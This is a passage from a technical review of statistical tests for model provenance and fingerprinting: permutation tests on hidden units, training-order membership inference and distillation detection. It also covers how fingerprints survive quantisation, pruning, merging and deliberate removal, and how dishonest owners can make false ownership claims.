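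The measured false positive rate also depends on which independent models are tested. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues included ten random forests, which are classifiers built from decision trees, and these were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Such models are easy to tell apart from the source, so adding more of them lowers the measured rate without making the test any less likely to falsely accuse a competitor who trained a similar network on similar data.

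### Chance over inputs and chance over models

A suspect repeats the source's response to 60 of 100 test inputs, while independent models repeat 30 on average. If every independent model has exactly a 30 per cent chance of matching on each input, the only source of variation is which inputs the owner happened to choose. The standard deviation of the matching rate is then

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046

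or 4.6 percentage points. The suspect is 30 points above the average, which is about 6.5 standard deviations. Chance would produce such a match less than once in a billion tries.

But independent models aren't all alike. One may have been trained on nearly the same data as the source, and another on quite different data. Suppose their true matching rates, the ones they would show over an unlimited number of inputs, have a standard deviation of 10 points. The two kinds of variation combine as

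√(0.046² + 0.10²) = 0.11

The suspect model is now only about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An independent model might match this well a few times in a thousand, so the evidence is still useful but much weaker.

More inputs reduce only the first kind of variation. With 10,000 inputs instead of 100, the first calculation would give an implausible 65 standard deviations, while the second would give 3.0. To estimate the second kind more precisely, the owner needs many models. If five independent models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 29. With 50 models, the range narrows to about 8 to 12.

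Some published p-values mostly reflect variation in the choice of pictures. Peng and colleagues, who use universal perturbations, apply a t-test to 20 fingerprints of the suspect and report p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁶. Each fingerprint comes from running a set of 100 pictures through the same suspect, so the 20 fingerprints show that its score would stay high with other pictures, but they are much weaker evidence about how high another independent model could score. In one of the more variable groups in their test, independent models had an average similarity of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and stolen models averaged 0.998. A single score near 1 is about three standard deviations above the independent average. Treating 20 scores from one suspect as independent observations makes the evidence look far stronger than that.

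An examiner can avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution by ranking the suspect among independent models. With 19 independent models, the p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however well the suspect matches. A p-value of 0.01 requires 99 models, and one in a million requires 999,999. An owner searching a large library needs p-values of around one in a million to keep false alarms rare, but nobody can train that many language models for comparison.

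### Shuffling the source's hidden units

Zhu and colleagues replace the reference models with shuffled copies of the source. Their permutation test gives exact p-values because of a known element of chance in how the source got its weights, namely the order of its hidden units. The argument has four steps:

1. Random initialisation treats all the hidden units in a layer alike, so every order of the units is equally likely at the start.
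2. Standard training methods also treat the units alike. If the developer had started with the same units in another order, training would have produced the same network with its units in that other order.
3. The finished source is therefore no more likely than any shuffled copy of it.
4. If the suspect is independent, its weights contain no information about which of these orders the source has. The real source then has an equal chance of coming first, last or anywhere in between when the examiner ranks it and the shuffled copies by their similarity to the suspect.

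With T shuffled copies and no ties, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies more similar to the suspect than the real source is) / (T + 1)

If the suspect is derived from the source, its units should still be in the source's order, so the source will be more similar to the suspect than any shuffled copy is. Ninety-nine shuffled copies allow a p-value as low as 0.01, as would 99 independent reference models, but shuffling needs no training. The p-value also needs no calibration on other models, unlike modelDNA's probability.

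This argument works for any measure of similarity, even a poor one. Earlier research had found plain distance between weights unreliable because some derived pairs were further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues got the right answer from the same distance by comparing it with the distances for shuffled copies of the same model. They suggest that this comparison puts each pair's distance on a common scale.

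### Matching the units

To get p-values far below 0.01 without making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues use a quicker version:

1. Describe each hidden unit by its row of incoming weights, or by its activations for a set of inputs.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every unit of the source and every unit of the suspect.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity.
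4. Measure how closely the matched positions agree with the original ones, using Spearman's rank correlation.

For a layer with h units, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the i-th unit's position in the source and the position of its match in the suspect. If every unit matches the one in the same position, r is 1. For an independent suspect, the matching is equally likely to come out in any order.

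A layer of four units has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so we can find the p-value by counting how many give a correlation at least as high as the observed one and dividing by 24.

| Positions matched to source units 1, 2, 3, 4 | Σ dᵢ² | r | Orders with r at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 of 24 | 0.17 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 14 | −0.4 | 19 of 24 | 0.79 |

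Four units can be ordered in 24 ways, so an independent suspect has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly, and the p-value can't be lower than that. With more units, this limit quickly becomes negligible. Ten units have about 3.6 million orders, and one layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units. For large layers, Zhu and colleagues convert the correlation r into a p-value with a t-distribution, which closely approximates the result of counting every order.

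They then combine the layers' p-values with Fisher's statistic, which Lineup also uses for turns of a conversation. This is valid because a developer could shuffle each layer without affecting the others, which makes the tests independent.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the source's random initialisation not favour particular positions and that its training not treat units differently according to their position. The common training methods SGD and Adam satisfy the second condition, but a method that gave the first unit a larger step size than the second would not. Zhu and colleagues also extend the proof to training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

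The proof makes no assumptions about how the suspect was trained, so the owner doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. The p-values stay valid even if both developers used the same data, or if the suspect was distilled from the source. Distillation uses only the source's outputs, which don't depend on the order of its hidden units.

A small p-value rules out independent starting weights, but not a shared random seed. The p-value is also valid only if the source's weights were fixed before the owner saw the suspect. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could take an unrelated suspect, rearrange the source's hidden units to match it as well as possible, and present the result as the original. Rearranging the units would not change the source's outputs, but it would make the p-value tiny. Publishing a hash of the source file before the suspect appeared would prevent this.

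### Results on 210 pairs

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. When they used distance with 99 shuffled copies, every related pair got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. With the matching method, every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could represent at full precision. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

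The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture, data and training method, but with different starting weights and data orders. Such pairs are the most likely to produce a false positive in a test of behaviour. The exact tests gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93 when comparing the two models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The proof already establishes the false positive rate, which one pair of models can't do, so the experiment is only a check.

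The test can provide evidence that one network was derived from another, but a large p-value isn't evidence that they're independent. If a copier reorders the hidden units, the real source is no more similar to the copy than a shuffled source would be, so the p-value usually isn't small.

### Giving up exactness

Zhu and colleagues have another version for what they call the unconstrained setting, where the suspect may have reordered units or a different architecture. It relies on two matrices, gate and up, that act on the same hidden units in the feed-forward part of many language models. The network multiplies each unit's gate value by its up value, so a copier who moves a row of one matrix has to move the matching row of the other.

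In the unconstrained version, the examiner matches the units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. Suppose a copier reorders the units of our four-unit layer, and the matching comes out as 3, 1, 4, 2. Compared with the original order, Σ dᵢ² is 10 and r is 0, so the exact test gives a p-value of 13/24, or 0.54, and misses the copy. But the gate and up matchings both come out as 3, 1, 4, 2, and two unrelated matchings would agree perfectly only once in 24 times.

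For an independent suspect, however, nobody has proved that the two matchings are unrelated. They come from the same inputs and the same hidden units, so they could still agree slightly more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues found that the results for the 141 independent pairs were close to evenly spread, as real p-values would be. All the related pairs had values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The separation is large, but these numbers aren't exact probabilities. The 21 models belong to six families, so the 141 independent pairs come from only 15 combinations of families. That is enough to reveal a high false positive rate, but not to confirm a rate as low as one in a million, let alone one near 10⁻³⁰⁸. Whether exact p-values are possible in this setting is still an open question.

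### Traces of the training order

The permutation test needs the suspect's weights. For a suspect that an examiner can only query, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data, another random choice that the owner already has on record.

Developers usually shuffle the data before training. A language model retains the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early, because later training partly overwrites what it learned before. A model derived from the source inherits this pattern, so it should assign slightly higher probability to the source's later examples. An independent model's probabilities should be unrelated to the source's shuffled order.

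The owner carries out the test in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the source's training data and note when the source saw each one.
2. Obtain the log-likelihood of each passage from the suspect, which is the logarithm of the probability that the suspect assigns to the text.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood from an independent reference model. This step is optional.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the results and the training order, and convert it into a p-value.

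Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood helps because some texts are much easier to predict than others. For example, a standard licence notice is highly probable under almost any model, no matter when the source model saw it. The table gives the average log-likelihood per token for five invented passages.

| Position in the source's training | Suspect | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
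| 1 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.98 | −3.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −1.96 | −2.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −3.95 | −4.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −2.43 | −2.50 | 0.07 |

The suspect's own figures have a correlation of −0.5 with the training order, since the first passage happens to be the easiest. The differences rise steadily and have a correlation of 1. Only one of the 120 possible orders of five passages gives a correlation of 1, so the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

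The p-value is exact because the source's developer was equally likely to have drawn any other shuffle of the training data. This holds with or without the reference model, which only makes the test more sensitive, but any reference model used must be independent of the source's training order. For Pythia-6.9B-deduped, a public language model, a test using 20 million tokens of queries gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with an unrelated Llama model as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a closely similar model.

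Real correlations are small, generally between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is about ten standard deviations above zero.

### Results on public fine-tunes

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers published the order of their training data. They report p-values on the order of 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, though strictly seven of their detailed results are above 10⁻⁸. In three of these exceptions the test essentially failed, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64. All three were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from.

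The test also found an apparent labelling error. EleutherAI trained one series of its Pythia models on a large text collection called the Pile and another on a version without duplicates. For the model published as Pythia-2.8B-deduped, the test gave a p-value of 0.91 with the order of the deduplicated data, but 10⁻⁶⁰ with the order of the original Pile. The model was almost certainly trained on the original, contrary to its documentation.

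### Access to the order and the probabilities

The owner needs a record of the order of the training data, or at least of a random sample. An outside examiner needs that record too, but many developers won't reveal their data, for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

As with the permutation test, the evidence depends on a record made before the dispute. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could query an unrelated suspect model, sort the passages by the likelihoods it assigns them, and present the sorted list as the training order. A signed log published during training, like the one in proof-of-learning, would be much harder to dispute.

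The test requires the suspect model's token probabilities. If a service returns only text, the owner can estimate them by sending the start of a passage and checking whether the reply begins with the passage's actual next token. With 3 million passages from OLMo-7B's training data, one attempt per passage gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and four attempts per passage gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a commercial model would cost only about $180 at May 2025 prices. But the estimate assumes about 56 million one-token replies, which a provider could easily notice. A hidden system prompt or chat template could also make it harder to measure the probability of the original text.

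The same researchers have a test for an owner who can't query the suspect and has only text it generated. The owner goes back to a checkpoint near the end of the source's training, repeats the rest of the training several times with the data in different orders, and checks whether the text is more probable under the real source than under the retrained copies. With very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for p-values below 0.001.

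The problem of counting reference models applies here too, since each retrained copy is one. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, Kuditipudi and colleagues had only two such copies and reported a median p-value of 0.0014 for 640 tokens. Ranking the source against two copies can't give a p-value below 1/3. They got the smaller figure by assuming a normal distribution and estimating its spread from two values, and they describe these p-values as approximate.

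### Similar behaviour from shared data

Tests that only compare behaviour can fail badly when two developers train on similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with a method that Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena had published earlier in 2025. The method counts how often two models produce the same token for the same prompt, and compares the result with the figures for reference models.

They applied it to Pythia-1.4B and its counterpart trained on the Pile without duplicates. The two models were trained in separate runs on largely the same data. The next table adds the p-values from the training-order test.

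| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relation | Share of matching tokens | p-value from the training-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on technical documentation | Derived | 0.771 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | Independent | 0.798 | 0.96 |
| Ten models from other families | Independent | 0.488–0.645 | – |

The independent model behaves more like Pythia-1.4B than the fine-tune does, so any threshold on the share of matching tokens that is low enough to flag the fine-tune also flags the independent model.

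Kuditipudi and colleagues used the ten other models as references and, with a standard test, estimated the chance of such a close match between independent models at about one in 100,000. None of the ten was a Pythia model, so the comparison didn't measure how similar two models trained on the Pile would be. The estimate also depends on assuming a normal distribution, since with only ten references, rank alone would have given a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

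Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with output probabilities. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models, the original LLaMA and Amber. Further training on code had changed CodeLlama's predictions, while the independent models had learned to predict much the same kind of general text as Llama 2. The permutation test classified all three models correctly.

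## How well fingerprints survive changes to the model

Further training on code greatly changed CodeLlama's predictions but left its weights recognisable. Reordering a model's hidden units moves most of its weights without changing any of its answers. Whether a fingerprint survives therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size, and static and dynamic evidence often fail in different cases.

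### Quantisation and light fine-tuning

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value that the smaller format can store. It rounds up about as often as down, so the direction of the weight vector hardly changes. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the weights of Mistral-7B v0.1 and those of a 4-bit copy, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. If the rounding errors are perpendicular to the original weights, a cosine of 0.998 means that the error vector is about 6 per cent as long as the weight vector. Light fine-tuning can change the weights by a similar amount, so modelDNA may label a 4-bit copy as a fine-tune, though it still finds the right parent.

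A quantised model computes nearly the same function as the original, so most dynamic evidence should survive quantisation. The most likely exception is evidence from inputs very close to a decision boundary. AttnDiff, which compares changes in attention, scored six quantised models between 0.945 and 1.000 against their base models. All six had also been tuned to follow instructions or to chat, so quantisation wasn't the only change.

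Fine-tuning weakens fingerprints that rely on prompts with preset answers more than it weakens weight comparisons or AttnDiff. Zhang and colleagues, who built AttnDiff, tested two versions of Llama-2-7B trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Both versions' weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the original's, and both had AttnDiff scores above 0.999. But one version gave ProFLingo's preset false answers to only 4 per cent of the prompts and the other to 28 per cent, perhaps because this training favoured true answers.

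One of REEF's scores in these experiments looks wrong. A version of Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning had a weight cosine of 1.0000 and gave all of ProFLingo's recorded answers, yet REEF, which compares activations, scored it at only 0.62. Nearly identical weights should produce nearly identical activations, so the set-up may contain a mistake. If so, the paper's comparison of AttnDiff with REEF is unfair to REEF.

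### Continued pretraining

The same paper compares Llama-2-7B with six models that other developers made by training it further. It measures output similarity as the share of the variation in the suspect model's raw outputs that a linear combination of the source model's outputs can reproduce.

| Derived model | Further training, in tokens | Weight cosine | HuRef | Output similarity | REEF | AttnDiff | ProFLingo |
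|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | >0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 24% |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | >0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 52% |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 42% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 28% |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 20% |
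| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.637 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 14% |

Each training step changes the weights slightly, but the changes add up over hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total change from Llama 2 to Llemma is perpendicular to Llama 2's weight vector, a cosine of 0.505 means the change is about 1.7 times as long as that vector. The outputs also drift, because Llemma's developers trained it on mathematics and the comparison uses general questions.

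REEF and AttnDiff hold up much better. Both compare how a model's responses to different prompts relate to one another, and further training apparently changes these relations little. The score still depends on the subject of the prompts. CodeLlama's AttnDiff score was 0.989 on the full set of prompts, which covers six subjects, but 0.963 on prompts about code and 0.906 on prompts about safety.

Llemma's cosine of 0.505 is strong evidence of derivation because independent models score much lower. The highest score among the four independent models in the HuRef experiment was 0.015. The permutation test also identified every related pair, including Llemma's. An examiner who required a cosine of 0.9 because most fine-tunes reach it would miss both Llemma and CodeLlama.

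Some of the 33 models that the AttnDiff paper classes as unrelated were probably related to the models they were compared with. The paper's reported precision implies that 7 of the 33 had a weight cosine above 0.5, and that 4 of those were above 0.9. These values are far higher than separately trained networks should produce. If some of the models were related, the paper's false positive rates are unreliable.

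### Pruning and changes of depth

Removing individual weights leaves the others unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the pruned and original weights can stay high. If a model has the weights 4, 3, 1 and 1, and a developer sets the two smallest to zero, the cosine similarity is still √(25/27), or 0.96. Three versions of Llama-2-7B pruned in this way had cosine similarities between 0.956 and 0.962 with the original. Their AttnDiff scores were above 0.99, but they gave only 12 to 18 per cent of ProFLingo's target answers.

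Removing whole units disrupts a direct comparison of weights much more. If a developer deletes the second hidden unit, the third moves into its place, and the examiner compares every later unit with the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues recorded a weight cosine of 0.000 for six Sheared-LLaMA models, which other researchers had made by cutting Llama-2-7B down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights. GhostSpec still recognised the smaller version, so the zero is not evidence of independence.

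Activation methods avoid the problem because they don't need matrices of matching shape. AttnDiff scored all six Sheared-LLaMA models at 0.988 or higher, and REEF scored them at 0.928 or higher. But when the AttnDiff paper tested Llama-2-7B with 20 per cent of the model removed at random, REEF's score dropped to 0.26 while AttnDiff's stayed at 0.996. Neither method needs models of equal depth, but the AttnDiff paper includes no model with added layers. SOLAR-10.7B, a deepened model that modelDNA can't match, would be a useful test.

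*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the AttnDiff team) found that fingerprints based on weights held up better than those based on behaviour for image classifiers. After 60 per cent of its weights were pruned, a CIFAR-10 classifier still gave the recorded label for 95 per cent of IPGuard's pictures. That figure was 78 per cent when an eighth of the filters were removed instead, and 80 per cent when the classifier was retrained. A fingerprint based on the weights of the early layers stayed at 98 per cent or higher throughout.

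### Merging and reparameterisation

Liu and colleagues' survey describes weight fingerprints as typically weak under merging unless a method explicitly handles it. The AttnDiff experiments suggest that they can survive merging when the parents are closely related. Across eight merging methods, the merged model had a weight cosine of at least 0.986 and an AttnDiff score of at least 0.998 with each parent tested, while ProFLingo's matching rate ranged from 22 to 74 per cent.

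These high scores are unsurprising, since the parents shared a base and were nearly identical before the merge. For the same reason, a merge will also closely match fine-tunes of that base that weren't used in it, so identifying the actual parents requires a method such as modelDNA's, which estimates the merge proportions.

Reparameterisation changes a model's weights but not its outputs, so it defeats a plain comparison of weights but doesn't affect black-box evidence. HuRef's matrix products and spectral methods tolerate reordering, but DeepJudge's white-box distances are vulnerable to it. Reparameterisation also leaves each attention table unchanged. Reordering the attention heads only reorders columns in AttnDiff's table, which doesn't affect the score.

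### Why distillation leaves no link between weights

A distilled model that starts from its own random weights never contains the teacher's weights. It receives only the teacher's outputs, and a vast number of different weight settings could produce nearly the same outputs. Training moves the student from its starting point towards one of these settings, and nothing in the process favours the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights.

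Zhang and colleagues report AttnDiff scores of at least 0.987 for four distilled models. As in LeaFBench, however, they compared each model with the base it started from, not with a separate teacher, so these scores don't show whether AttnDiff can link a distilled model to its teacher.

FuseLLM-7B is closer to a real test. Its developers started from Llama-2-7B and trained it to imitate the combined outputs of several models, including MPT-7B. AttnDiff gave it a similarity of 0.996 with Llama-2 and 0.785 with MPT, which suggests that MPT's influence is detectable. But the paper also reports a similarity of 0.219 between Llama-2 and MPT, and unless the test inputs differed, at least one of these three figures is wrong. The scores are cosines, so the first two correspond to angles of about 5 and 38 degrees. Llama-2 and MPT can then be at most 43 degrees apart, so their similarity should be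 at least 0.72.

### Detecting distillation from behaviour

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for signs that a model has become more like a particular teacher. They need an earlier version of the suspect, from before the suspected distillation, and access to the probabilities that both versions assign to a text. Their method has four steps:

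1. Send the same public prompts to every candidate teacher and collect the answers.
2. Compute each answer's average negative log-likelihood per token under the suspect. A lower value means that the suspect finds the answer more probable.
3. Compute the same quantity under the earlier version, and subtract the suspect's value from it.
4. Average the differences for each teacher and choose the teacher with the largest average.

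Suppose teacher A's answers have a value of 0.90 under the earlier version and 0.60 under the suspect, while teacher B's have 0.50 and 0.45. Lower values mean more probable answers, so B's answers are more probable under the suspect, perhaps because they are simpler. But A's value fell by 0.30 and B's by only 0.05, so the method chooses A. Comparing likelihoods without the subtraction identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 7 students of Llama-3.3-70B and for none of the 12 students of the other two teachers.

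| Task | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the teacher from 4 candidates | 19 students that the researchers trained | 19 of 19 |
| Choose the teacher from 10 candidates | 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 7 of 7 |
| The same, using only R1's final answers and not its reasoning | The same 7 | None |
| Decide whether the teacher is among the candidates, for new students | The 19 students, in 76 cases | 82.9% |
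| The same, for new teachers | The 19 students, in 76 cases | 60.5% |

When the teacher is among the candidates and its reasoning is visible, the method works very well. In one run, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But commercial services often hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, which weakens the method for many of the models named in public accusations of distillation. The method is also less reliable when the teacher was given unusual instructions. When Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers written in a special format, the method identified the teacher for only two of them. Showing the candidate teachers some of the student's answers beforehand raised this to three.

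The yes-or-no question is harder, and it is usually the one in dispute. Guessing would be right half the time, so 60.5 per cent accuracy for new teachers is modest. The method reports a match when the best candidate leads the second by more than a threshold, but that lead depends heavily on the teacher. The full test also requires statistical significance on two sets of prompts. When the threshold was set using other students of the same teachers, the test detected every student of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B. When the threshold was set using other teachers, the test named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students after the researchers removed the right one from the list.

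In all the negative cases, the student's real teacher was missing from the list. The experiment included no models that had learned without a teacher, so it doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly identify such a model as a student. Candidate teachers may also have learned from one another, or from the same published answers, so a match with one could reflect the influence of another.

Other recent experiments report perfect detection in narrower settings:

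- Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained reference models of both kinds, some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers, and used them to convert a suspect's score into a p-value. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B suspects, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The independent models had seen no other model's reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on reasoning in general.
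- *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses the way a mixture of experts assigns tokens to its different parts. For black-box models, its researchers trained substitutes to imitate the teacher and the suspect, and compared the substitutes' assignments. The accuracy was 100 per cent, but with only DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and small students.

An owner can also watermark the teacher's outputs in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this with students of 24 architectures. At a p-value of 0.01 and a low sampling temperature, the test flagged every student under one watermark setting and about half under another.

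### Deliberate removal

The changes described so far are mostly ones that developers make for ordinary reasons. A copier who knows how a fingerprint works can also try to defeat it, and several families of fingerprint have failed under such attacks.

In *REMOVALNET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked four dynamic methods for image classifiers, including IPGuard and DeepJudge. In each experiment, none of the methods recognised any of the ten altered copies. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard's average matching rate was 6 per cent or lower, compared with 88.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The altered copies lost about three percentage points of accuracy, which left them about as accurate as separately trained models.

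In the 2025 classifier study, Zhang and colleagues found an attack that reduced the model's accuracy even less, from 88.3 to 87.6 per cent. It lowered the scores of three boundary methods and one method based on early-layer weights from 100 per cent to between 39 and 52 per cent. Scores in this range could still be useful evidence if independent models score much lower, but the paper gives that comparison only for its own fingerprint, on which independent models scored 2.5 and 6.3 per cent.

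Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten black-box schemes for language models against a host who controls the model. Between 65 and 100 per cent of the test queries failed, depending on the scheme. All of them failed for ProFLingo and RoFL, which both use optimised prompts. Most of the other schemes are watermarks. The model generally lost little performance, for example less than 5 per cent for instructional fingerprinting.

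None of these three papers tests attacks on HuRef, GhostSpec, AWM or AttnDiff, so the better record of these methods is partly due to a lack of testing. The HuRef team did try to remove the similarity by further training, but that is only one kind of attack.

### Replies and their limits

Defenders can base a fingerprint on something the model needs in order to work. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint uses the parts of the early-layer weights that matter most to accuracy. It stayed at 100 per cent under their own attack, and pushing it below 50 per cent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 31.7 per cent. However, that second test changed the weights at random, and a copier who optimised the changes might do less damage to accuracy.

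Another defence is to keep the test inputs secret and replace any that become known. AttnDiff (Zhang et al.) trained a model to hide its similarity on 12 of 60 prompt pairs. Its score on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but on 60 new pairs it was still 0.991. The experiment used one pair of related models and only 96 training steps, so it does not show what a copier with more computing power could do.

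Bin Adil and Aamir recommend combining independent signals, so that a copier has to defeat all of them. Disagreement between signals can also be informative. For example, a suspect with a low weight cosine but nearly identical singular values looks like a disguised copy. But signals that all come from the weights aren't really independent, and one reparameterisation can disrupt several at once. More tests also create more chances of a false positive. If an examiner runs four independent tests, each with a 1 per cent false positive rate, and accepts a match on any of them, the combined rate is nearly 4 per cent. Requiring all four to match would nearly eliminate false positives, but a copier could then escape detection by defeating just one test.

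Combining static and dynamic evidence should help more because the two fail under different changes to the model, but it requires white-box access. The table compares them by type of change.

| Change | Comparing weights | Comparing activations or attention | Preset answers and boundary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Cosine near 1 | AttnDiff 0.945 or higher | Should mostly survive, except closest to the boundary |
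| Light fine-tuning | Cosine near 1 | Near 1 in most tests | ProFLingo 24–52%, lower after some preference training |
| Continued pretraining | Cosine falls to about 0.5, still far above independent models | 0.986 or higher | ProFLingo 14–28% |
| Removing single weights | Cosine about 0.96 | Near 1 | ProFLingo 12–18%; IPGuard 95% or higher |
| Removing units or layers | Plain cosine can fail; spectra can still match | AttnDiff 0.98 or higher; REEF varies | ProFLingo often below 10%; IPGuard 78% or higher |
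| Merging related models | Cosine 0.986 or higher | AttnDiff 0.95 or higher | ProFLingo 22–74% |
| Reparameterisation | Plain cosine fails; HuRef and spectra tolerate reordering | REEF and AttnDiff tolerate reordering; DeepJudge fails | Unaffected |
| Distillation from a random start | No link to detect | No reliable evidence yet | Likelihoods can identify the teacher in favourable conditions |
| Deliberate removal | An early-layer fingerprint failed; HuRef and spectra are largely untested | DeepJudge failed; AttnDiff passed one small test | Failed in most tests |

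## False accusations and disputed cases

A copier isn't the only person with a reason to manipulate a fingerprint. An owner may want to accuse a competitor whose model is independent, and most research on fingerprints assumes that owners are honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, dropped that assumption. (This is a third Liu group, separate from the teams behind the hashing method and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*.)

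In some schemes, the accuser gives a judge the source model, a set of test inputs and the recorded response to each. The judge runs the inputs through the source and the suspect, and upholds the claim if the share of responses that match the record exceeds a threshold for both models. An honest accuser chooses inputs to which only models derived from the source should give the recorded responses. A dishonest accuser can instead submit inputs that lead most models for the task, including unrelated ones, to the same wrong answer. The judge sees only the finished inputs and can't tell from the matching rates which kind they are.

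Such inputs exist because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained models. The accuser can prepare the evidence without access to the suspect model, even before anyone has trained it.

### How often false claims succeeded

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints, and argue that all are vulnerable. They tested four of the watermarks and two of the fingerprints. The two fingerprints were conferrable examples and dataset inference, which tests whether the suspect learned from the source's training data by comparing how far a model's decision boundary lies from that data and from other data.

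The result depends on the threshold. A strict judge could set it at the lowest score of any known copy, but real copies would then easily escape detection. Liu and colleagues consider a threshold halfway between the scores of copies and independent models more realistic. The table gives both thresholds for CIFAR-10 and the halfway threshold for Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. The figures are matching rates in per cent, except those for dataset inference, which are normalised effect sizes.

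| Scheme | CIFAR-10: halfway threshold | CIFAR-10: strict threshold | CIFAR-10: independent suspect | Amazon: halfway threshold | Amazon: suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermark (EWE) | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 | 68.0 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 55.5 | 68.4 |
| DAWN, a watermark in a service's answers | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
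| Conferrable examples | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 | 14.1 | 99.9 |

The CIFAR-10 suspect in the table had a different architecture and different training data from the accuser's model, which is the hardest setting for the accuser. Every false claim passed the halfway threshold, both in this setting and on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but their figures show that DAWN also resisted them in the CIFAR-10 setting.

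The Amazon result is less impressive than it looks for the five schemes that use matching rates, because the face task had only two labels. A model that guessed at random would match about 50 per cent of the time, which is above the halfway threshold for four of the five. The result for dataset inference is more worrying, because the effect size for Amazon's service rose from 0 with honest evidence to 99.9 with manipulated evidence.

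Dataset inference can also produce false accusations even when no one is dishonest. An independent CIFAR-10 model could reach an effect size of 90 just because its training data resembled the source model's.

The accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to pass every halfway threshold against a suspect model with 86.3 per cent accuracy. The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer from false accusations, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

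### What a dated commitment settles

An owner can limit later manipulation by publishing a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of the model, the test inputs, their recorded responses and the owner's identity. The hash fixes the contents without revealing them, and an independent service records the date.

If an owner registers a model and 100 test inputs in January and a competitor releases a model in June, the owner can't have fitted the inputs to the competitor's answers or rearranged the registered model's hidden units to resemble the competitor's. The dates are also evidence of who had the model first if both companies claim that they did.

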